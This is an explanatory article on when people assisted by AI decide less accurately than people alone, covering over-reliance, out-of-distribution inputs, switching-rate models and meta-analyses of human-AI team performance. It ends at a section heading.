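# When people with AI assistance do worse than people alone: undetected AI errors and unfamiliar inputs

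## What the team is compared with, and when an AI is outside its training data

Nurses, pilots and many other people now make decisions with recommendations from a computer. These recommendations usually help, but people assisted by artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes decide less accurately than they would have alone. This typically happens when the AI is wrong and the user cannot tell. An AI tends to be wrong more often on cases unlike those it learned from, so this subject also includes what makes a case familiar or unfamiliar to an AI.

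AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, describes an imaginary nurse on a night shift in an understaffed surgical wing. Alarms have gone off all night, most of them for nothing, and an AI dashboard rates the patients' vital signs to help the nurse find the alarms that matter. One chart is labelled "low risk", so the nurse moves on to other patients. Minutes later that patient's oxygen level plunges. The patient's heart rate had been climbing slowly for hours, but the rating had not reflected this. Morey, Rayo and Woods have also tested a tool of this kind on nursing students and nurses. Hospitals already use such tools. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, hundreds have adopted one machine-learned deterioration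 score since its release in 2017. They have reason to, because nurses and physicians often fail to recognise deterioration, and an electronic early warning system can improve their performance.

### The person, the AI and the team

One night isn't enough to tell whether the nurse would have caught the rising heart rate without the dashboard. To find out, a researcher needs to measure three kinds of accuracy across many patients. The first is the *human-alone baseline*, the accuracy of comparable people on the same cases without the AI. The second is the accuracy of the AI alone, with its recommendations taken as the final decisions. The third is the accuracy of the *team*, a person who makes the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

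In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish *augmentation*, where the team does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In one experiment they discuss, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%, so the team achieved augmentation but not synergy. The same experimenters also had people classify birds in photographs, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%, which is synergy.

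A team can also do worse than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose that people alone are right on 80% of cases, the AI on 75%, and the team on 70%. This is a far worse result than the one with the hotel reviews, because people would have done better without the AI. A team that does worse than the AI but better than people alone has still gained from the advice.

The relevant comparison depends on the alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as on most hospital wards, the choice is between the person with the AI and the person without it, so the test is augmentation. Where the AI could decide by itself, people who propose a team usually hope for synergy. The distinction matters because, on average across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams achieved augmentation but not synergy.

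The invented team can score 70%, lower than either of its members alone, because of which recommendations the person takes. Suppose there are 100 cases with two possible answers each. The person and the AI would both be right on 60 cases, only the person on 20, only the AI on 15, and neither on 5. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever the two agree. When they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20 cases that the person had right, but on only 5 of the 15 that the AI had right. The table sorts the results into four outcomes.

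| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendation** | Correct decision: 65 cases | Under-reliance: 10 cases |
| **Wrong recommendation** | Over-reliance: 20 cases | Correct decision: 5 cases |

*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. The nurse who moves on from the "low risk" patient is over-relying on the AI. A nurse who ignores a correct "high risk" rating after a night of false alarms is under-relying on it, and the patient may come to the same harm. The team's 70 correct decisions are the 65 right recommendations it accepted plus the 5 wrong ones it rejected. A person who always knew which side to believe would have reached 95. When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation may still choose another wrong answer.

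*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information. *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Someone can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased, because nothing on the screen or at the bedside contradicts it.

### Familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and errors

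A deterioration model is trained on the records of past patients. Each record holds one patient's measurements, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure, and what happened to that patient afterwards. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model ends up with patterns that, in those records, separated the patients who deteriorated from those who did not. Developers normally test the model on records they held back, but if these come from the same hospitals, a good score is evidence mainly about how the model performs on similar patients.

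A case is *in-distribution* if it resembles the data the AI learned from. It is *out-of-distribution* if it differs from that data in a way that can make the learned patterns fail. *Distribution shift* is a change in the cases an AI is given, compared with its training data. It can happen when a hospital opens a new ward or buys a different scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call such shifts "the norm rather than the exception" in the real world.

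Two kinds of unfamiliar input are easiest to see with images. In a covariate shift, the image looks different from those in training but the right answer is the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats is given a cartoon cat. In a semantic shift, the image belongs to a class that was missing from training. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" cannot be right about an airplane, but it may still be confident. Training rewarded it for finding whatever features separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may share some of those features with one of the two.

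Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A common method for spotting unfamiliar inputs measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its internal features for the two were similar. A user who takes an AI's high confidence as a sign that an input resembles its training data can therefore be badly mistaken.

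Shifts in tables of numbers are harder to see. Suppose a model that predicts deterioration learned mostly from patients whose hearts speed up as they get worse, and a hospital then uses it on a ward where many patients take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. A steady pulse is weaker evidence that a patient is stable on this ward than it was in the training records. Every number in the patient's row still looks ordinary, and only the relation between the numbers and the patient's risk has changed.

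Hospitals use scores developed in one population on patients from another. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* describes early warning scores as often based on rules of thumb or on data from one specific group of patients. Some hospitals in the United Arab Emirates use the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians recommends. When researchers there trained models on a local hospital's records, the best model beat the score by 0.096, on a similar scale that runs from guessing to perfect separation. The gap may partly reflect distribution shift, but it does not measure the effect of that shift, because the new models differed from the score in method as well as in data.

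*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs from inputs that a model gets wrong. It defines a model's scope as the set of cases the model answers correctly, and compares this with the set of cases that resemble the training data. The two sets only partly overlap, so a model may answer an unfamiliar case correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

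In their illustration, they brighten an image classifier's test photographs in steps. The classifier labelled 94% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the brightness rose. It still correctly labelled a washed-out photograph of a cat at the strongest setting, and it mislabelled some unaltered photographs, including one of a frog.

The series also has no obvious point at which the photographs stop being in-distribution. At the first step they already differ from the training images, yet four in five answers are still right. Guérin and colleagues note that, strictly, only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution. They mention a cleaner definition, under which a set of cases is out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. But that definition applies to sets, so the nurse can't use it for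 a single patient.

An AI can also make errors on inputs within its training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign. The sign appears on the ordinary roads where the vehicle is meant to drive, but so few training images contain it that the model may never learn it. Settings that produce the best overall score in training can have the same effect, because an error on one rare sign barely changes that score.

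A designer might add three kinds of information to the nurse's dashboard. An *explanation* shows why the AI gave a recommendation, for example through highlighted vital signs or a written rationale. A *general warning* is a notice that the AI can err, or of how often it errs, without identifying the cases. A *case alert* is a notice that the AI is less reliable on a particular case. An alert based only on how unfamiliar the patient is will miss errors on familiar patients and cast doubt on some correct recommendations.

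### Origins in aviation and process control

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) raised the same worry about operators who monitor automatic systems in industrial plants and cockpits. She pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task" for two reasons. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. And when a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer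 added to their workload, so over-reliance was not the cause.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured the loss directly by comparing people with and without an aid on a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 (41%), against 0.18 (3%) for those without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes related trials in which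 virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. This roughly matched the aid itself, which was right on 88. Compared with people alone, the students with the aid therefore showed augmentation over the whole task but did much worse on the events where the aid gave no prompt.

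## Why advice can make a person less accurate

Any advice that is sometimes wrong, like the flight aid's, helps accuracy on some cases and hurts it on others. For a yes-or-no task, a short formula gives the net effect.

### The balance of gains and losses

Suppose a person would give a certain answer to each case without help, and then sees the AI's answer. When the two agree, the person has no reason to change anything. When they disagree, one of them must be right, because there are only two possible answers. Switching to the AI's answer gains a correct decision if the AI is right and loses one if the AI is wrong. Let *a* be the rate at which the person switches when the AI is right, and *b* the rate when the AI is wrong. Then:

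change in accuracy = *a* × P(AI right, person wrong) − *b* × P(AI wrong, person right)

Advice makes the person less accurate when *b* × P(AI wrong, person right) is larger than *a* × P(AI right, person wrong), where each P is a share of all cases. For the invented team that scored 70%, the AI was right and the person wrong in 15 of 100 cases. The team got 5 of those right, so *a* was one third. The AI was wrong and the person right in another 20 cases. The team got 15 of those wrong, so *b* was three quarters.

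McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) similarly model advice by comparing the decision a person makes after a recommendation with the one they would have made without it. They use this framework to interpret how different recommendation algorithms performed in an online experiment that simulated hiring.

Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong switches equally often in both cases, so *a* equals *b*. The change in accuracy is then *a* times the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's, which puts the team's accuracy between the two. To achieve synergy, the person has to switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The team can do worse than both the person and the AI alone only if the person switches more often when the AI is wrong, as the person in the invented team did.

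### A worked example with unfamiliar cases

Now suppose that the person is right on 80% of both familiar and unfamiliar cases, while the AI is right on 90% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. An AI can score 40% on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance, if a pattern it learned points to the wrong answer, as a steady pulse might on the ward full of patients taking beta-blockers. Suppose also that the person's errors and the AI's are independent within each type of case, and that when they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time, whichever of them is right.

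| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% |
| AI wrong, person right | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |
| Change in accuracy | 0.6 × (18 − 8) = +6 points | 0.6 × (8 − 48) = −24 points |
| Team | 86% | 56% |

The AI's advice lowers accuracy on an unfamiliar case by four times as much as it raises accuracy on a familiar one. The team is therefore less accurate than the person alone when more than 20% of the cases are unfamiliar. At exactly 20%, the team, the AI alone and the person alone are all 80% accurate.

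The person can avoid the loss on unfamiliar cases by getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If *b* falls to 0.1 while *a* stays at 0.6, accuracy on those cases returns to 80%. If the person instead trusts all of the AI's advice less, so that both fall to 0.1, accuracy is only 76%, because the person also rejects most of the advice that would have corrected a mistake.

The difference is larger over a whole workload, because a person who becomes more sceptical in general also gives up gains on familiar cases. If one case in ten is unfamiliar and both rates are 0.6 on all cases, the team is right 83% of the time. If both rates fall to 0.1 on all cases, over-reliance drops sharply, but the team is right only 80.5% of the time. If the person is sceptical only on unfamiliar cases, with both rates at 0.1 there and 0.6 elsewhere, the team is right 85% of the time. Researchers who find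 less over-reliance therefore also need to measure accuracy before concluding that decisions have improved.

### Why users accept wrong advice

The nurse's dashboard displays "low risk" the same way whether or not the rating is correct, so the label doesn't help the nurse decide when to switch to the AI's rating. A confidence score can also stay high when a patient's data are quite unlike the training data. The nurse needs other information to recognize when a rating is doubtful.

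When AI errors are rare, experience gives people little reason to doubt the AI's advice. In the worked example with one unfamiliar case in ten, the person and the AI disagree on 29% of cases, and the AI is right in 59% of those disagreements. Someone who cannot tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones would do best to follow the AI every time, and would then be right on 85% of cases. This rule is reasonable on average, and experience will tend to reinforce it, but it leads to over-reliance on unfamiliar cases. There, the AI is right in only 14% of disagreements, and a person who always follows it is right on 40% of cases, down from 80% alone.

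The person's own evidence may also be too weak to justify rejecting the advice. If an AI judges independently of the person and is right 85% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the person should keep a conflicting answer only if their own evidence makes them more than 85% sure of it. A nurse with a faint sense that something is wrong will usually be less sure than that. Examining the patient more closely might give the nurse stronger evidence, but it takes time away from other patients.

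Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that the effort of checking can make it rational to accept advice that is worse than one's own judgment. Their user either accepts the AI's answer or works the case out alone. A correct decision earns a reward *g*, a wrong one brings a penalty *l*, and working the case out costs effort *c* whatever the result. Comparing the expected payoffs, the user accepts the advice when:

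P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − *c* / (*g* + *l*)

Consider a task where a correct answer earns 8, a wrong one loses 2, and the effort of checking the advice counts as a loss of 1. A user who would otherwise be right 80% of the time will accept any advice that is right at least 70% of the time. The user does this even knowing both figures, because the effort saved makes up for losing up to ten percentage points of accuracy. This gap shrinks as the reward and penalty grow, but it disappears only when checking takes no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier run experiments that varied the effort of checking.

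Based on the model, Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for independent work, with 180 participants in three groups of 60. Each participant had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 classes, with the AI's label and a rough confidence level on the screen. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A fixed-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A targeted-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

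Pay had a large effect on reliance. The baseline group accepted the AI's label without trying to solve the image themselves on 50.5% of images, compared with 13.0% for the fixed-bonus group and 19.9% for the targeted-bonus group. The 13.0% figure understates the fixed-bonus group's reliance, because people in that group often chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Several said they did this for the money.

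The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The baseline group was right on 64.3% of images, the fixed-bonus group on 63.2% and the targeted-bonus group on 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a test statistic of 5.04. But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group, an effect of that size would ordinarily give a statistic of about 0.5, when about 2 is needed for significance. On the images that people tend to get right and the AI wrong, where the theory predicts a gain, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, but groups of 60 are too small to establish that difference either. All three groups had the AI, so comparing them can't show whether its advice made anyone less accurate than they would have been alone.

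### Mistakes in combining two sources

On tasks with numerical answers, people can settle between their own answer and the algorithm's instead of keeping theirs or switching. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who know something relevant that the algorithm does not. They hypothesised that people use *naive advice weighting*, in which they average their own prediction and the algorithm's with the same weights every time, whether or not they have useful private information.

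A shop manager might always order the average of an algorithm's sales forecast and their own. One week the algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, but the manager knows of a street festival outside the door and expects 160. The manager orders 130, which is too few. The next week the algorithm again predicts 100, and the manager, who has no special knowledge this time, guesses 120 and orders 110. The guess only adds random error. The manager should have relied less on the algorithm in the first week and more in the second, so a different fixed weight would improve one week's order at the expense of the other's.

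In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and her colleagues asked participants to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. They found the bias they expected and attributed a 20% to 61% increase in prediction error to it. This increase measures the effect of combining the predictions badly, not whether participants would have done better without the algorithm. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for what they privately knew, and error fell by 34%.

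These results bear on unfamiliar cases because a person's private information is sometimes what makes a case unfamiliar to the AI. A nurse who knows that a patient takes beta-blockers, and that the model has no record of the drug, has a specific reason to discount a reassuring score. But a nurse who gives the model's scores a fixed weight would discount this one no more than any other.

A different mistake arises when the person and the AI know mostly the same things. If the person treats the AI's view as independent of their own, they count the shared evidence twice, which economists call *correlation neglect*. Radiologists made this mistake in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

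A clinician who mistakes an AI's verdict for independent evidence can greatly overestimate the chance that a patient has a rare disease. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A clinician and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it, and each raise a false alarm on 1% of those who do not. After one alarm, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two alarms based on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the AI has only reread the clinician's X-ray and always reaches the same verdict, its alarm adds no information. The chance is still 6.5%, while a clinician who neglects the overlap believes it is 83.1%.

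The switching formula does not capture this kind of agreement, because the clinician's answer need not change. The harm comes from too much certainty, as when a clinician starts a risky treatment that a 6.5% chance would not justify. On a ward where patients take beta-blockers, a steady pulse could lead both the nurse and the AI to underestimate a patient's risk, and the nurse could take their agreement as confirmation.

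Amin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for squared error and some related measures, the reduction in error from showing someone an AI's output equals the value of the new information in it, minus a penalty for using it badly. For an ideal reasoner the penalty is zero, so seeing the output never makes them less accurate, because they can always ignore it. A real person becomes less accurate whenever the penalty is larger than the value of the information.

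To find out when that happens, they model the person and the AI as each averaging some of the cues in a common pool. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If it is below one half, the AI's output helps even a person who neglects the correlation, however weak the AI is. If it is above one half, the output does harm until the AI's precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) passes this threshold:

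(2 × overlap − 1) × (precision of prior knowledge + precision of the person's evidence)

If a person's own evidence is exactly as precise as the prior knowledge and the overlap is two thirds, the threshold is two thirds of the precision of the person's evidence. The best policy is to withhold any AI weaker than that. If the overlap is above three quarters, no AI, however good, gives synergy with this person.

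However, the harm in this region is small. For the person just described, the formula of Amin and colleagues gives a squared error at most about 2% higher than without the AI, or about 7% higher with an overlap of 85%. These figures are low partly because Amin and colleagues assume the person knows exactly how precise the AI is and is mistaken only about the overlap. On unfamiliar cases, a user is likely to be mistaken about the AI's accuracy too, and that mistake produced the 24-point loss in the worked example.

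### A fact-checking experiment

People can also give an AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to measure this without assuming any particular theory of how people reason. The researchers' AI gives the probability that a statement is true, calibrated so that, for example, 80% of statements rated 0.8 are true. They then estimate how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing each probability. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right 80% of the time at 0.8, so if people who see that rating are right less often, they are responding to it too little.

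In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and saw the right answer after each statement. They were right on 73.5% of statements, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 0.5, and following it would have been no better than guessing, participants were right 62% of the time. But they did worse than the AI alone when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

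A second stage, in September 2024, included a condition without AI assistance. People alone were right on 68.9% of statements, people with the AI's assessment on 72.3%, and the AI alone on 73.3%. The advice therefore produced augmentation (people did better with it than without it) but not synergy (they did not outperform the AI alone). The most accurate policy was to let the AI decide the statements on which it was confident and leave the rest to people, which gave 74.9% accuracy when those people saw the AI's assessment and 74.7% when they did not.

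Agarwal and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the AI about as much as they should have, but put too much faith in their own information. Participants who called a statement definitely false were wrong 29% of the time, even when they could see the AI's assessment. The accuracy figures alone could not establish this explanation, because people who overrate their own evidence and people who underrate the AI's can produce exactly the same pattern of accuracy. The researchers needed further assumptions about how people form beliefs to tell the two apart. The distinction matters in practice because information about the AI's accuracy would do little for someone whose mistake is overconfidence.

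Participants also put in less effort when the AI seemed more confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it gave a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5. Some of that gap may exist because statements that are easy for the AI are slightly easier for people too. In the comparison between conditions, which avoids this problem, the AI's assessment reduced measures of effort such as time and web searches by 9% to 11%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the resulting loss of accuracy was small. Reduced effort could matter more on unfamiliar cases, because a person who looks less carefully when the AI is confident will have a worse answer to fall back on when the AI is wrong. The switching formula doesn't account for this effect because it takes the person's initial answer as fixed.

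The experiment is also limited evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the researchers calibrated the AI on statements from the same database that participants judged, and told participants that they could take its probabilities at face value. After a distribution shift, statements rated 0.9 might be true much less than 90% of the time, and under-responding to the AI would then protect people from its errors. Compared with someone who always follows the AI, a person in the worked example who switches to its answer in 60% of disagreements is 4 points less accurate on familiar cases but 16 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate an AI as its cases change, if they change slowly.

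For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would still leave some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They made this estimate without new participants, by assuming that people would respond to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

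Their second stage gives some idea of how reliable such predictions are. They had used the first stage to predict the accuracy of five policies, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. But people without assistance did better than predicted, and people with it did worse. Because these small errors were in opposite directions, the predicted gain from the AI's assessment was 6.2 points, nearly double the actual gain of 3.5.

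A formal model is enough to prove that advice may harm even a rational user and to identify the quantities that determine whether it does, but not to estimate those quantities. The worked example uses invented figures for the switching rate (60%) and the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar cases (40%), and it assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. Estimating the real figures requires experiments in which comparable people decide the same cases with and without the AI.

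## What the pooled results of 106 experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a study had to report how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together, with enough statistics to compare them. The first search found 5,126 papers. In the end, 74 papers qualified, and they described 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of an AI or measured performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 results, or *effect sizes*. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after input from the AI, as the nurse does with the dashboard.

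Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual participants' scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If people alone get 70% of cases right, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with an AI get 75%, *g* is about 0.5. It is positive when the human-AI team did better than the baseline and negative when it did worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

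### Two baselines with opposite results

Teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (average *g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (average *g* = +0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74).

The first figure compares the combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone, so it isn't evidence that AI makes people worse at their tasks. In 249 of the 370 results, the better of the two was the AI. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, told MIT Sloan, his business school, that the combination "was statistically significantly worse", which is true only of this comparison. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), states the comparison.

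The gain over people alone may be somewhat smaller than 0.64. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when journals or researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern only in the comparison with people alone and chose not to correct for it.

### How often teams did worse than people alone

People can do better with AI assistance on average and still do worse in many experiments. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) write in *The Value of AI Advice* that a survey of research from January 2020 to June 2023 found 56 papers in which people with AI assistance did worse than people alone. The dates match those of the search by Vaccaro and colleagues, but the number is doubtful because their meta-analysis includes only 74 papers. Losses in three quarters of those papers would be hard to reconcile with an average gain of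 0.64.

The published counts put a lower limit on how often the team did worse than the person alone. In 175 of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team was less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In 150 of those, the team was less accurate than the AI. In the other 25, or 8% of the 315 results, the team beat the AI, so it must have been less accurate than the person. The true share could be much higher, because some of the 150 teams that did worse than the AI may also have done worse than the person.

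After allowing for chance variation in each experiment, the effects of AI assistance on people's performance have a standard deviation of about 0.63. If they follow a bell curve centred on 0.64, about 16% of them are below zero, or roughly 60 of the 370. This rough estimate makes 56 plausible as a count of effect sizes, but it could be a count of papers only if almost every negative effect came from a different paper.

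### When teams did better or worse

The table shows the average *g* for several groups of results.

| | Effect sizes | Against the better of the two | Against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
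| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | +0.66 |

The largest difference depends on who is better alone. When the AI was better, teams usually landed between the person and the AI, as the switching formula predicts for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. When the person was better, such people would have lost accuracy by listening to the AI. Teams in this group instead did better than the person alone, so participants must have had some ability to pick out the AI's good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. (In this group both columns compare the team with the person, and the two figures differ only because they come from different statistical models. When the researchers analysed the group separately, both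 were +0.39.)

Teams also did better on creation tasks, such as writing, than on decision tasks, when compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This difference between task types was statistically significant, but the teams' gain over the better of the two on creation tasks was not, because there were only 34 effect sizes. Most tasks that resemble the nurse's are decision tasks, where teams still did clearly better than people alone.

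Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either comparison. That doesn't rule out an effect in a particular setting, because the experiments differ in many other ways and an explanation could help people on some cases while misleading them on others.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Few of these experiments used systems like today's chatbots, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. The average *g* was +0.53 when people with AI were compared with people alone, and −0.35 when they were compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second average comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments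 tested the AI alone.

The newer figure suggests that better AI has not removed the shortfall against the better of the human or the AI working alone. That shortfall had seemed to be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the earlier meta-analysis found none overall among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Two other findings differ from the earlier ones. Teams in the new analysis beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger than the person. Gains over people alone were also larger in experiments that showed explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such differences as hypotheses because they tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. The +0.53 includes gains in speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

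The automation adds some uncertainty because the researchers themselves checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers, but AI systems from different families can make the same mistakes.

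### Feedback and learning

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for features that help or hinder learning, such as practice rounds, the number of cases and whether participants found out the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback during the main task, and those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

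Compared with the better of the person and the AI, teams without feedback had an average *g* of −0.17, and teams with feedback +0.12. The evidence for a difference was weak. It was stronger among experiments that also explained the AI's recommendations:

| | Effect sizes | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
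| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The researchers report a Bayes factor of 21 for these experiments, meaning the results are 21 times as probable if feedback matters as if it does not. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. One interpretation is that people need to see some of the AI's mistakes before they can use an explanation to spot others.

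This is thin evidence for giving people both explanations and feedback. The 24 effect sizes come from four papers, and their interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned feedback to some participants and not others, so something else about the experiments with feedback could explain their better results, although the difference kept the same direction when Berger, Burton and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time. The reanalysis also has 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original table has 142, even though the reanalysis took its coding of explanations from the original data.

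The reanalysis also doesn't show whether feedback keeps people from doing worse than they would alone, because it compares teams only with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Feedback is also harder to provide on a hospital ward than in an experiment. A nurse may find out hours later, or never, whether a "low risk" label was correct, and Berger, Burton and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

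### Right and wrong advice

These averages all combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time.

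The results imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. Overall, accuracy rose by about 3 points, mainly because the advice was right more than three times as often as it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, its advice would lower their overall accuracy once it was wrong in slightly more than half of cases.

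The researchers also estimated that when people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. They switched much less often than the invented person in the worked example, who did so 60% of the time. With the estimated rates, the advice in that example would lower accuracy on unfamiliar cases by about 7 percentage points instead of 24, and raise it on familiar cases by 4.5 points instead of 6. The team would become less accurate than the person alone once more than about 40% of cases were unfamiliar, compared with 20% in the original example.

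These rates may be too low for a nurse who sees the AI's rating straight away. In half of the datasets, the same people judged each case with and without the AI, and someone who has already given an answer may be reluctant to change it. People may also respond differently when a case looks strange to them.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a method in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. The independent method was 4.45 points more accurate across all cases, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. A hospital that chose between the two methods by overall accuracy would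 pick the one that catches fewer of the AI's errors.

### Few unfamiliar cases

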